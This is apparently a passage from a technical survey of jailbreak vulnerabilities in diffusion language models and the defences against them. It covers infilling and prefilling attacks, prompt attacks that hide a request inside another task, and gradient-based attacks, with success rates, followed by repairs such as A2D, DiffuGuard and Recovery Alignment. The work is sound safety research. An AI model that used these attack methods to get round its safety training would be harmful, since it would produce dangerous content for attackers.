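In the worst case, $\delta$ is 1 and the text is certain to be unsafe when the last 32 steps begin. If each step multiplies the distance by 0.9, the final probability of an unsafe answer is at most $0.9^{32}$, or about 3 percent. If the factor is 0.99, the limit is about 72 percent, and reaching 3 percent would take about 335 steps. With a factor of 0.9 but only the 12 or so steps that DiffusionGemma averages, the limit is 28 percent.

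To check the assumption, He and colleagues sampled several complete texts from the model at each step and counted how many contained a phrase from a list of refusals. Across 100 JailbreakBench requests under GCG, the estimated distance for LLaDA 1.5 fell as denoising progressed. They also ran PAIR, ReNeLLM and AutoDAN-Turbo on all three diffusion models. On HarmBench, each attack succeeded less often against these models than against GPT-4o.

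### Problems with the argument

The bound assumes that each step multiplies the text's distance from safety by a factor below 1. The proof only multiplies these factors together to show that many steps bring the text much closer to safety, so the bound adds nothing to the assumption. It is still unknown whether the factor stays below 1 while a model is under attack.

The bound from He and colleagues assumes that an attack disturbs one step and that the model then recovers. There is good reason to doubt this assumption for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak prompt stays in the context and the network processes it again at every step. He and colleagues justify the assumption by describing denoising as a movement towards text that training has made likely. Safety training may have made refusal the likely response to a plain harmful request. But if an attacker finds a wording that makes compliance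 more likely than refusal, the same process should move the text towards compliance.

#### The measure of safety

In their formal analysis, He and colleagues define a safe text as one made up entirely of tokens from a safe list. In their experiment, they count any text with at least one of 28 phrases as safe. The phrases include "illegal", "Hello!" and "As an", so a set of harmful instructions passes as safe if one sentence begins "As an example". Wen and colleagues' results show that a keyword search can miss harmful answers in practice. For MMaDA on JailbreakBench, the judge found 33 harmful answers, but only 25 answers had no refusal phrase, so at least eight of the harmful answers contained one.

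The estimated distance could also fall for a reason unrelated to safety. Early in the process, the canvas is mostly blank and the sampler draws tokens independently of each other. Even a model that is certain to refuse will often produce a garbled refusal, because independent draws can mix words from different phrasings, as when "New York" and "Los Angeles" become "New Angeles". A keyword search misses many of these garbled refusals and detects more refusals as the text becomes coherent.

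He and colleagues also compare attacks by the product of the estimated factors. They estimate each factor as the ratio of two consecutive distances, so all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\frac{D_{T-1}}{D_T} \cdot \frac{D_{T-2}}{D_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{D_0}{D_1} = \frac{D_0}{D_T}$$

The product depends only on the first and last distances, and the last distance is the share of finished answers without a refusal phrase. A product well below 1 therefore shows that the attack often ended in a refusal phrase, which the keyword score already showed, but it does not show whether each step helped.

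#### Samplers that can't revise

Like LLaDA's sampler, the one He et al. describe can't replace a word such as "Sure" once it has kept it, so the words of agreement that vanished must have been guesses it had not kept. Discarding uncertain guesses may still offer some protection, but it can't undo an opening that the model predicted confidently.

The GCG experiment is also an odd test of diffusion. GCG targets models that write from left to right, so He and colleagues forced LLaDA 1.5 to reveal its tokens in that order. The model was therefore writing much like an autoregressive one when they measured the 16 percent. Wen and colleagues let the model reveal tokens in any order within each block of 32, and they measured 15 percent for the same attack, model and benchmark. They used a different judge and output length, but the two results don't suggest that writing in a free order made the model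 safer.

DiffusionGemma's sampler can revise tokens it has already kept. Google DeepMind demonstrates this with an arithmetic problem in which the model had to state the answer before the working. Gemma 4 began with −1, worked through the calculation and then corrected its answer to −25. DiffusionGemma's first draft also had −1, but this changed to −15 in the next step and then to −25, and the canvas was finished after five steps. The sampler could in principle also change a compliant opening into a refusal, or the reverse, but Google DeepMind has not published a comparable trace for a harmful request.

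#### The choice of autoregressive models

GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B are poor controls. Llama-3-8B is about the right size, but its training data and safety training were different, and He and colleagues took its 50 percent figure from another paper instead of running the attack themselves. GPT-4o is far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model and can follow elaborate instructions that a weaker model can't, so a higher attack success rate may partly reflect that capability. *Refuse without Refusal* describes the same difficulty in comparing autoregressive models with each other. Developers rarely disclose their safety training, so the study relies mainly on base models, which could be trained under controlled conditions.

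### A counterexample from the same study

He and colleagues also found an attack that denoising does not filter out. It hides the harmful request inside a harmless-looking structured task for the model to complete. On JailbreakBench, 86 percent of LLaDA's answers and 33 percent of Dream's were judged harmful. On HarmBench, the figures were 78 and 14 percent. The attack requires only an ordinary prompt, with no second model to refine the wording.

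The idea comes from ReNeLLM, an attack designed for autoregressive models. In tests by He and colleagues on LLaDA, ReNeLLM's rewriting step alone succeeded on 9 percent of JailbreakBench requests, compared with 63 percent for the full method, so most of the attack's success came from placing the request inside another task. This fits the view that denoising moves a text towards whatever the prompt makes likely, since an answer that completes a table or a story rarely starts with a refusal.

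The distance measure gives mixed results. On LLaDA 1.5, it stayed high throughout the process under ReNeLLM, as the theory requires for a successful attack. On the original LLaDA, however, He and colleagues report that it fell steadily under all four attacks they plotted, including ReNeLLM. An attack can evidently succeed most of the time even when the distance falls.

They also tried their attack on Gemini Diffusion and got unsafe output for 5 of 10 JailbreakBench requests. They call the result preliminary because they had to enter the prompts by hand, as Google offered no public API. With ten trials, the true rate could be from about 19 to 81 percent. They report no results for the same requests without the attack or for an autoregressive Gemini model. The test therefore shows that a prompt alone can jailbreak the system, but not whether diffusion makes this easier or harder.

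In both studies, Dream never gave more harmful answers than LLaDA or LLaDA 1.5 under attacks that used only the prompt, but this resistance does not extend to attacks that fix part of the answer in advance.

### Matched comparisons

A fair test would compare two models that differ only in how they generate text. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that this can be done on a small scale. It trained one model of each kind with the same data, dimensions, optimizer, number of steps and hardware. The diffusion model took 4.7 percent longer to train and learned more slowly, but the autoregressive model began to overfit earlier. The largest difference was in variety. Across 1,000 generated samples, 93.4 percent of the diffusion model's openings were unique, compared with 3.3 percent of the autoregressive model's.

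That difference might affect refusals, which usually begin with one of a few stock phrases. But the study is about training and text quality, and testing the effect on refusals would require giving both models safety training. There appears to be no equally well-controlled comparison of refusals from 2026 or earlier.

An easier test of He and colleagues' claim would be to send DiffusionGemma the same harmful requests in both of its writing modes, varying the step limit in diffusion mode. Most refusals would fit on a single canvas, where the sampler can still revise every word. If denoising protects the model, harmful answers should become rarer as the step limit rises, up to the point where the text stops changing.

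## Why does refusal fail once part of the answer is fixed, and what repairs it?

Refusal fails because safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin an answer when none of the text is fixed yet. If part of a compliant answer is already in place, the model reverts to its basic skill of writing text that fits its surroundings. Of at least six proposed repairs, a training method called A2D has the best results against this weakness. It cut the success rate of the main attack from more than 80 percent to less than 4 percent on three small open models.

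### Shallow alignment

The problem predates the current diffusion models. In 2024, Qi and colleagues showed that safety training of autoregressive models mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They called this shallow alignment. Even a model without safety training will usually go on to refuse after "I'm sorry, but I", so training gains most of its benefit by making that opening likely. It has little effect on what the model writes after a different opening. Some services let users write the first words of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. If those words express agreement, the model often complies.

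Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, looked for the same pattern in LLaDA. They took 150 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and revealed the answers one token at a time to two versions of the model: the base version and the chat version. Before each new token, they compared the two versions' predictions for it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_S)\;\|\;q_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_S)\big)$$

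Here $x$ is the request and $y_S$ are the tokens revealed so far. The divergence is zero where chat training has changed nothing. It was high for the first few tokens and then fell quickly, whether the tokens were revealed from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. So in a diffusion model, safety training mainly affects the first tokens revealed, which can be anywhere in the answer.

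### Fixed text anywhere in the answer

Prefilling an autoregressive model fixes only the beginning of an answer. With a diffusion model, a person who controls the canvas can fix text at any position and leave gaps for the model to fill. Training teaches the model to fill each gap with whatever fits the text on both sides, so if that text belongs to a harmful answer, harmful words fit best. The sampler can't delete the fixed text, and there may be no natural place for a refusal.

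Wen and colleagues built an automated attack on this weakness. On JailbreakBench, a judge model found 90 percent of Dream's answers harmful under this attack, compared with 11.5 percent under ReNeLLM, the best earlier method. The attack succeeded less often on the other models, at 81 percent for LLaDA and 79 percent for both LLaDA 1.5 and MMaDA, even though Dream had resisted ordinary jailbreaks far better than they had. A reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly barely reduced the success rate.

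The attacker needs control of the canvas, which anyone running an open model has but an ordinary chat user doesn't. For a closed model, the provider would have to offer an editing or infilling service that accepts fixed text inside the answer. Wen and colleagues compare this with prefilling, which Anthropic's interface allowed when they wrote and OpenAI's did not. A provider can block the attack by refusing such input, but would then be unable to offer infilling. Restricting where users may leave gaps is only a partial solution. Under the tightest limit that Wen and colleagues tried, the attack still succeeded on 31.5 percent of HarmBench requests with LLaDA.

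### What safety training leaves unchanged

Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, attribute the weakness to safety training, which teaches the model to give safe answers starting from a fully masked response, and almost never from one that already contains words of agreement.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Let $s$ be the state of the canvas after a few denoising steps. The probability of a harmful answer from an empty canvas is a sum over all such states:

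$$p(\text{harm} \mid \text{empty}) = \sum_s p(s \mid \text{empty})\; p(\text{harm} \mid s)$$

Safety training lowers the overall rate of harmful answers, but it can do so by making dangerous states rare without changing what happens in them. Suppose that one canvas in a thousand contains words of agreement after the first few steps, and that 90 percent of those canvases lead to a harmful answer. Together they add only 0.09 percentage points to the overall rate, so fixing them during training would lower it very little. But an attacker who puts the model directly into such a state succeeds 90 percent of the time.

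Yamabe and Sakuma measured how little of a harmful answer must be fixed for refusal to fail. They had three models write 128 tokens in 128 steps, and at a chosen step replaced the model's predictions with a harmful answer before the usual remasking. When they did this at the first step, only one token of the harmful answer remained after remasking, but it raised the attack success rate against LLaDA on JailbreakBench from 2 to 21 percent. When they intervened at step 16, the rate exceeded 80 percent for all three models.

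Once the sampler keeps an early word of agreement, that word biases all later steps towards compliance. This works against the gradual removal of unsafe text that He and colleagues attribute to denoising.

The weakness also helps attackers who can only change the prompt. Yamabe and Sakuma adapted GCG, a gradient-based search for harmful prompts, to target the model's first denoising step. Their version succeeded on 58 percent of JailbreakBench requests with LLaDA and 49.5 percent with LLaDA 1.5. The LLaDA 1.5 rate is about three times what He and colleagues measured with ordinary GCG, and close to the figure they cited for an autoregressive model. Most of the apparent advantage of diffusion therefore disappears when the attack suits the model. The search needs the model's weights, so ordinary users of a closed service can't run it.

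### Training on attacked canvases

The most direct repair is to show the model examples of the attack and train it to refuse. Wen and colleagues call their version refusal-aware denoising. They took about 10,000 harmful instructions from two public collections, converted them into the format of their own attack, and paired each with a standard refusal. During training, the attack text stays visible and the model has to restore the masked refusal.

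After this training, the attack's success rate on LLaDA fell from 81 to 25 percent on JailbreakBench and from 55.5 to 32.5 percent on HarmBench. On tests of ordinary ability, scores fell from 32.4 to 27.5 in graduate-level science (GPQA) and from 51.5 to 47.8 in reasoning (BBH), but rose slightly in school mathematics (GSM8K). Wen and colleagues used no general training data to preserve these abilities, so adding some might reduce the losses.

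The more serious limit is that the model was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, so it may have learned to recognise that format rather than harmful text in general. Even with this overlap, a quarter of the JailbreakBench attacks worked.

Recovery Alignment, the method that Yamabe and Sakuma propose, covers a wider range of situations. It starts with a harmful request $q$ and a harmful answer $r$, and hides part of the answer as the sampler would after $s$ denoising steps. The model completes the canvas from that state $r_s$, and a separate reward model scores the finished text $r_T$ for safety. Training then maximises the expected score:

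$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(q,r)}\big[R(q, r_T)\big], \qquad r_s \sim m_s(\cdot \mid r), \quad r_T \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, r_s)$$

Here $m_s$ is the masking rule at step $s$. The model has to return to a safe answer without prescribed wording, even if it must write the refusal around a few harmful tokens that it can't remove. Qi and colleagues had similarly proposed training autoregressive models to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning.

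Yamabe and Sakuma report that the method greatly reduces the weakness in three open models and improves resistance to ordinary jailbreaks, without clearly lowering performance on eleven benchmarks. It needs no new data, since existing datasets pair harmful requests with harmful answers. But each training example requires a run of the denoising process, and the result is limited by how accurately the reward model scores safety.

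### A2D: an end token in every harmful gap

A2D gives the model a target for each individual gap. If the text is harmful, the right prediction for every masked position is the end-of-text token, whatever word stood there originally. The method otherwise follows the usual training for masked diffusion. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ masked at rate $t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(y_i^\star \mid x, y_t)\right], \qquad y_i^\star = \begin{cases} \text{end token} & \text{if the answer is harmful} \\ y_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

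Take the sentence "Water the ferns twice a week in summer" as a harmless stand-in, and suppose that the training data label it as harmful. It has eight words, which we can treat as eight tokens. At a masking rate of 0.25, two of them might disappear:

Water the □ twice a week in □

Before training, the model might give "ferns" a probability of 0.60 and the end token 0.05 in the first gap, and "summer" 0.50 and the end token 0.10 in the second. Under ordinary training, the targets are "ferns" and "summer", and the loss is

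$$\tfrac{1}{0.25}\,(-\ln 0.60 - \ln 0.50) \approx 4.8$$

Under A2D, the target in both gaps is the end token:

$$\tfrac{1}{0.25}\,(-\ln 0.05 - \ln 0.10) \approx 21.2$$

The large loss pushes the weights towards predicting the end token. Once that token's probability reaches 0.90 in both gaps, the loss falls to about 0.8. The other six words stay visible, so the model learns to stop even when most of a harmful answer is already there. At a higher masking rate, it learns to stop when only one or two harmful words are visible, and at a rate of 1 it sees only the request. Safety training from an empty canvas lacks this variety.

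To keep the model from ending every answer, Jeung and colleagues also trained it on safe answers to both safe and harmful requests, using the ordinary targets for these examples. They drew 30,000 examples in total from BeaverTails, a public collection of requests and answers with safety labels.

The table shows success rates on HarmBench, in percent, before and after A2D. "Infilling" is Wen and colleagues' attack.

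| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infilling | 82.9 → 1.3 | 82.7 → 3.5 | 84.4 → 0.0 |
| Prefilling | 69.6 → 1.9 | 67.7 → 3.8 | 64.0 → 0.0 |
| PAIR | 77.5 → 12.3 | 70.6 → 11.3 | 11.0 → 3.8 |
| ReNeLLM | 56.5 → 16.7 | 58.3 → 22.1 | 41.5 → 9.4 |

A control experiment suggests that the training targets matter more than the data. Jeung and colleagues trained the models to give ordinary refusals to harmful requests from BeaverTails, but the infilling attack still succeeded on 79.6 percent of requests with LLaDA and 85.4 percent with Dream. In a harder test, a harmful answer was complete except for one sentence. Models trained with A2D almost never supplied that sentence, while each of the other training methods failed in more than 60 percent of cases with Dream.

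The protection is weaker against ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside another task. The model produces the end token only if it detects that the text is harmful, and hiding the request makes that harder.

#### The cost of A2D

The effect on ordinary ability was small. Average scores on general tests changed by less than one point for all three models. Mathematics scores fell by 0.8 to 2.1 points, and coding scores stayed level or improved.

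Jeung and colleagues found no unjustified refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. But on 70 long prompts that look harmful but are safe, LLaDA's compliance rate fell from 55.7 to 47.1 percent, a drop of about six prompts. Dream's rate fell slightly, and LLaDA 1.5's rose.

The choice of token matters mostly for these side effects. On LLaDA, training with "the", "claim" or an unused symbol as the stop signal also kept the infilling attack's success rate at or below 3.1 percent, but scores on the knowledge test MMLU were 3 to 8 points lower than with the end token. Models already fill unused space with long runs of end tokens, so A2D extends an existing behavior.

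The end token can also be used to detect harmful requests. If its probability in the first gap exceeds a threshold at the first denoising step, the software can stop immediately. A threshold of 0.9 made refusals six times faster and wrongly rejected 1.6 percent of harmless test prompts. Lowering it to 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times faster, but wrongly rejected somewhat more harmless prompts. A user whose request is stopped this way gets an empty answer, without the explanation that a normal refusal can give.

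### The case for aligning the middle

Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, argue that safety training should concentrate on the middle of the answer. They fixed short phrases at different positions in LLaDA's answers to 100 harmful questions. When a phrase of agreement was fixed at the start, the model often agreed and then quickly changed to a refusal. When a phrase continuing a list of steps was fixed later in the answer, the model often began to refuse but then returned to the harmful task. The attack succeeded more often the later the phrase came.

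They also found that prompts have little influence over the middle of the answer. A GCG search could force a chosen phrase at the start of the answer in 33 percent of cases, but at the thirtieth token in only 2 percent. The middle therefore seemed a good place for a defence, since it strongly affects the result and is hard for an attacker to control.

Their method, MOSA, uses reinforcement learning to make a refusal likely between the 20th and 60th tokens. For each harmful question, it takes one safe sentence and one harmful sentence at random from two fixed lists. It then finds the position $k$ in this window where each sentence is most probable, and rewards the difference:

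$$R = \max_k \log p_\theta(\text{safe sentence at } k) - \max_k \log p_\theta(\text{harmful sentence at } k)$$

A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. Each safe sentence ends with an end-of-text token, so a harmful answer should stop early even if its opening is generated. Training on 3,000 questions took about 12 minutes on two A100 chips.

Xie and colleagues tested LLaDA with eight attacks that change only the prompt. On HarmBench, the attacks succeeded 61 to 80 percent of the time against the original model, depending on the attack and the judge. They succeeded 22 to 36 percent of the time against a version with the same training applied to the first tokens, and 2 to 15 percent against MOSA. MOSA lowered scores by 1.5 points in school mathematics, 0.5 in general knowledge and 2.4 in coding. Like A2D, it was less effective when the attack hid the request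 inside a complicated story.

None of the eight attacks fixes text in the answer. This omission is serious here because the argument for MOSA assumes that attackers can't reach the middle of the answer, but anyone who controls the canvas can. MOSA also trains from a fully masked answer, the starting point that Yamabe and Sakuma blame for the weakness. They tested MOSA and found that it does not solve the problem.

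#### Does the middle matter most?

Later evidence contradicts the claim that the middle of the answer is the most sensitive part. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) fixed the same phrase at five positions in a 128-token answer. The phrase was an agreement for the chat models and a refusal for the base models, which have no safety training. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to StrongREJECT requests.

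| Model and fixed phrase | No phrase | At 1% of the answer | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, agreement | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream, agreement | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |

Both phrases had their greatest effect at the start. The results, from September 2026, also show that the weakness persists in these models.

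The two studies used different phrases, which may explain the disagreement. A phrase that announces a list of steps leads to harmful text after it, so placing it late leaves less room for that text. A phrase that continues a list implies earlier steps, so placing it late can turn more of the answer into instructions. Nobody appears to have tested this by trying both phrases at every position. A defence that works at any position is safer than one that relies on either study's result.

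### Repairs during decoding

Two other methods leave the weights alone and change how the sampler chooses tokens.

Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, combine two such changes. The first adds randomness to the choice of which predictions to keep. The usual rule keeps the most confident predictions, which can favour words of agreement over slightly less confident words of refusal. DiffuGuard instead ranks each prediction by

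$$(1 - \alpha_n)\cdot \text{confidence} + \alpha_n \cdot \text{random number}, \qquad \alpha_n = \alpha_0\left(1 - \frac{n-1}{N-1}\right)$$

where $n$ is the current step and $N$ the total. The random part is largest at the first step and falls to zero at the last, since early tokens have the most influence on safety and late randomness would damage the text.

The second change is a check after the first block. The software compares the network's internal state for the plain request with its state for the full input, including any fixed text. A large difference suggests that the added text has changed how the model treats the request. The software then masks part of the block again, bans the tokens that were there, and has the model fill the gaps.

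DiffuGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 47.9 to 27.8 percent across four models and six sets of attacks. The rate was 14.7 percent when the prompt also included a safety reminder. Without the reminder, DiffuGuard lowered the infilling attack's success rate from 98.7 to 51.9 percent on LLaDA and from 99.2 to 6.9 percent on Dream.

Li and colleagues switched off one part at a time and found that the check provided almost all the protection against infilling. With randomness alone, the attack still succeeded on 98.1 percent of requests to LLaDA. Randomness also caused most of the drop in LLaDA's school mathematics score, which fell from 74.7 to 71.7 with both parts but only to 74.5 with the check alone. Randomness helped slightly against ordinary jailbreak prompts, but a provider worried mainly about infilling might leave it out.

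The check requires the plain request as separate text. Benchmarks supply this, and an infilling service could too if users entered the request and the canvas separately. An attacker who mixed the two would make it harder to find the right text for comparison.

#### Keeping early refusals

Wang and colleagues found that in 98 percent of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was the model's top prediction at some early position. The sampler kept such a word in only 4.1 percent of those cases, compared with 98 percent for safe answers. They conclude that the model often predicts a refusal, but that this prediction weakens before the sampler acts on it.

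The 98 percent figure probably overstates this. The list of refusal words for LLaDA includes "but", "information" and "provide", which are also common in compliant answers. Wang and colleagues filtered out words that also appear in harmless answers, but they took those answers from programming tasks, where such words are rare. How long the signals lasted is better evidence. They lasted 21.3 steps on average in safe answers and 7.4 in unsafe ones.

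The RAEC method fixes a refusal word in place if refusal words stay probable for three steps in a row. It checks the first eight positions during the first eight steps. At each of the three steps, the combined probability of the refusal words must exceed both a small threshold and the combined probability of words such as "sure" and "here", and at least one refusal word must be among the ten most likely tokens. The sampler then fixes the most likely refusal word, at most twice per answer.

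RAEC lowered scores on both tests of ordinary ability by 0.5 points or less, but it improved safety only modestly. On HarmBench, the infilling attack's success rate fell from 40.5 to 34.0 percent with LLaDA and from 26.5 to 12.8 percent with Dream. PAIR's success rate fell from 48 to 36 percent with LLaDA. RAEC can only strengthen a refusal that is already forming, and an attacker who fixes text at the start of the answer leaves few of the first eight positions free.

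### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Changes | Models tested | Infilling attack on LLaDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-aware denoising | weights | LLaDA | 81 → 25 (JailbreakBench) |
| Recovery Alignment | weights | three open models | – |
| A2D | weights | LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5, Dream | 82.9 → 1.3 (HarmBench) |
| MOSA | weights | LLaDA | – |
| DiffuGuard | sampler | LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5, Dream, MMaDA | 98.7 → 51.9 (AdvBench) |
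| RAEC | sampler | LLaDA, Dream | 40.5 → 34.0 (HarmBench) |

A dash marks a repair without a comparable figure.

Before any repair, the infilling attack succeeded on 81 percent of JailbreakBench requests with LLaDA in Wen and colleagues' test, 87.5 percent in Jeung and colleagues', and 8 percent in Wang and colleagues'. Differences in judging explain little of this gap, since two people who reread the answers in Wang and colleagues' test found only 12 and 14 percent harmful. Wang and colleagues must have run a weaker version of the attack or used settings that made it less effective, so RAEC's final rates do not show how it would perform against the original attack. A2D still has the best evidence, because it nearly eliminated an attack that had succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

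Attackers may still find ways around these defenses. The attacks in Jeung and colleagues' main comparison all predate A2D, so none targets its end-token signal. Xie and colleagues adapted three attacks to MOSA by aiming them at the middle of the answer, and the success rate stayed near 5 percent, but these attacks, too, changed only the prompt.

Whom a repair protects against depends on whether it changes the sampler or the weights. A user who downloads an open model can remove DiffuGuard and RAEC by running it with a different sampler. Changes to the weights, such as A2D, come with the download, though further training can undo them. A company that hosts a model controls both the sampler and the weights, so it could combine A2D with the DiffuGuard check.

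All the tests used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none used a commercial one. The 100-billion-parameter version of LLaDA2.0 also has open weights, so outside researchers with enough computing power could test the repairs at a larger scale.

DiffusionGemma does not use masks, so most of these methods would have to be adapted for it. Its ability to revise tokens may help against the kind of early error that Yamabe and Sakuma studied, but not if whoever runs the model restores the same harmful text after every step.

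## How are they trained to reason with reinforcement learning, and what does that change?

Developers train diffusion models to reason by having them answer problems, scoring the answers, and changing the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The technique comes from autoregressive models and is harder to apply to diffusion models, because each update depends on the probability of a whole answer, which a diffusion model can't calculate exactly. Researchers have found several ways to work around this problem since 2025. The best raised LLaDA's score on competition mathematics from 32 to 44 percent, and on small Sudoku puzzles from 27 to more than 99 percent. Researchers know much less about how this training affects safety.

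### Policy gradients and GRPO

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that chooses outputs with certain probabilities. Given a prompt $c$, the model writes an answer $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(x \mid c)$, and a reward function $R$ scores it. The reward can be a simple check, such as whether the final number is right, so nobody has to write a model solution. A policy gradient method raises the expected reward by following

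$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(c, x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid c)\big]$$

Each sampled answer changes the weights in the direction that makes that answer more likely, in proportion to its reward.

The usual version for language models is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the others. The survey by Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, gives the formula for this relative score, called the advantage:

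$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Suppose the model answers a problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong answer gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so a clumsy step in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive one. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on training.

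GRPO also limits how much training can change the model. For each token, it divides the current probability by the probability the token had when the model wrote the answer. With a limit of 20 percent, a token that had a probability of 0.50 in a good answer earns no further credit once it passes 0.60. A separate penalty grows as the model's predictions move away from those of a frozen copy, called the reference model.

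### The missing probability

All of this requires the log-probability of a finished answer. An autoregressive model supplies the exact value in one pass.

A diffusion model provides only a bound on the likelihood, and estimating that bound well takes a lot of computation. Nie and colleagues needed 128 random maskings for a stable estimate, each with its own pass through the network. A group of eight answers would take 1,024 passes for one version of the model, and GRPO may need probabilities under three: the current model, the one that generated the answers, and the reference. Computing the gradient also requires storing intermediate results from the current model's passes.

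### A one-pass estimate

Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, were the first to apply policy gradients to a masked diffusion language model, and they replaced the 128 passes with one. They mask the entire answer $o$, run the network once, and read off the probability it gives to each token that the model actually wrote:

$$\log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) \approx \sum_{k} \log p_\theta(o_k \mid q', \text{all masks})$$

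The prompt in this formula is $q'$, a version of the original prompt $q$ with some tokens masked at random. Generating answers is slow because each one takes many denoising steps, so it helps to make several updates from the same batch, but too many lead to overfitting. Masking different tokens for each update gives the model slightly different versions of the data. Zhao and colleagues found that this let them make more updates per batch and reach the same reward in much less time.

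The one-pass estimate ignores all dependence between the tokens of an answer. In the earlier example where "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally good answers, a model that reveals one token at a time writes "New York" half the time and never writes "New Angeles". The one-pass estimate gives "New York" and "New Angeles" a probability of one quarter each. Rojas, Lin and colleagues (2025) criticize the estimate for this bias in *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization*.

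Reinforcement learning still works to a degree. Zhao and colleagues trained LLaDA's chat version in two stages, first with supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 difficult questions and then with reinforcement learning. The questions came with worked solutions that include checking intermediate results and backtracking from dead ends. The table shows accuracy in percent with 256-token answers on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500), Countdown (combining three numbers to reach a target), and four-by-four Sudoku.

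| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 32.4 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| Worked solutions only | 78.8 | 32.6 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 79.8 | 37.2 | 31.3 | 12.9 |
| Both | 81.1 | 38.6 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Reinforcement learning alone produced most of the gain on every task. Training on worked solutions beforehand helped most on Sudoku, where it added 3.8 points. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the four tasks. They tested each model at intervals and reported the best result, which makes the gains look slightly larger than a single planned test would. Later papers on these benchmarks do the same.

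### Reducing the noise in the bound

Other teams kept the likelihood bound and looked for cheaper ways to estimate it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, worked on direct preference optimization, the training on answer pairs that LLaDA2.0 also received. It does not sample new answers during training, but it needs the same log-probabilities. With bounds in their place, the loss for a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$ is

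$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[B_\theta(y_w) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \beta\big[B_\theta(y_l) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

where $B_\theta$ and $B_{\text{ref}}$ are the bounds under the current and reference models, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Each of the four bounds is a noisy estimate. The noise makes training erratic, and because the logarithm in the loss is curved, it also causes a systematic error. Suppose the expression in the outer brackets is really 0, which gives a loss of 0.69. If random masking makes it come out as $+2$ half the time and $-2$ the other half, its average is still 0, but the average loss is 1.13. Zhu and colleagues prove that both the systematic error and the extra variance are small if the variance of this expression is small.

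LLaDA 1.5 reduces the variance of its likelihood-bound estimates in three ways. It uses eight maskings per bound, which is practical for preference training, gives each masking its own masking rate instead of trying several at the same rate, and uses identical maskings for the current model and the reference model. Sharing maskings requires no extra computation and can have a large effect, because the two models are similar and tend to do poorly on the same maskings. If each estimate has a variance of 4 and the two have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their difference falls from 8 with separate maskings to $4 + 4 - 2 \times 0.9 \times 4 = 0.8$ with shared ones.

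LLaDA 1.5 is LLaDA after training on 350,000 preference pairs. It scored higher than LLaDA by 4.7 points in school mathematics, 3.0 and 1.8 on two programming tests, 4.0 in instruction-following, and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness.

Rojas and colleagues reduced the number of passes to two or three, which is few enough for GRPO. Using 1,000 texts, they found that most of the noise came from the random choice of masking rate, and much less from the choice of which tokens to mask at that rate. The loss also rose smoothly with the masking rate across the texts. The bound is the area under that curve, and because the curve is smooth, a few well-chosen points are enough to estimate it. Their method, GDPO, therefore fixes the masking rates in advance by Gaussian quadrature, a standard rule for numerical integration. The simplest version uses two rates, about 21 and 79 percent,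 and averages the results. When checked against estimates from 1,024 random maskings, the fixed points gave lower error and variance than random ones for the same number of passes.

GDPO also compares whole answers instead of single tokens. It uses one ratio between the new and old model for each answer, $\exp(B_\theta - B_{\text{old}})$, which suits a reward that also applies to the whole answer. Rojas and colleagues report that it improved LLaDA consistently and beat d1's method on most of their mathematics, planning and coding tests.

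### Why a lower bound misleads for bad answers

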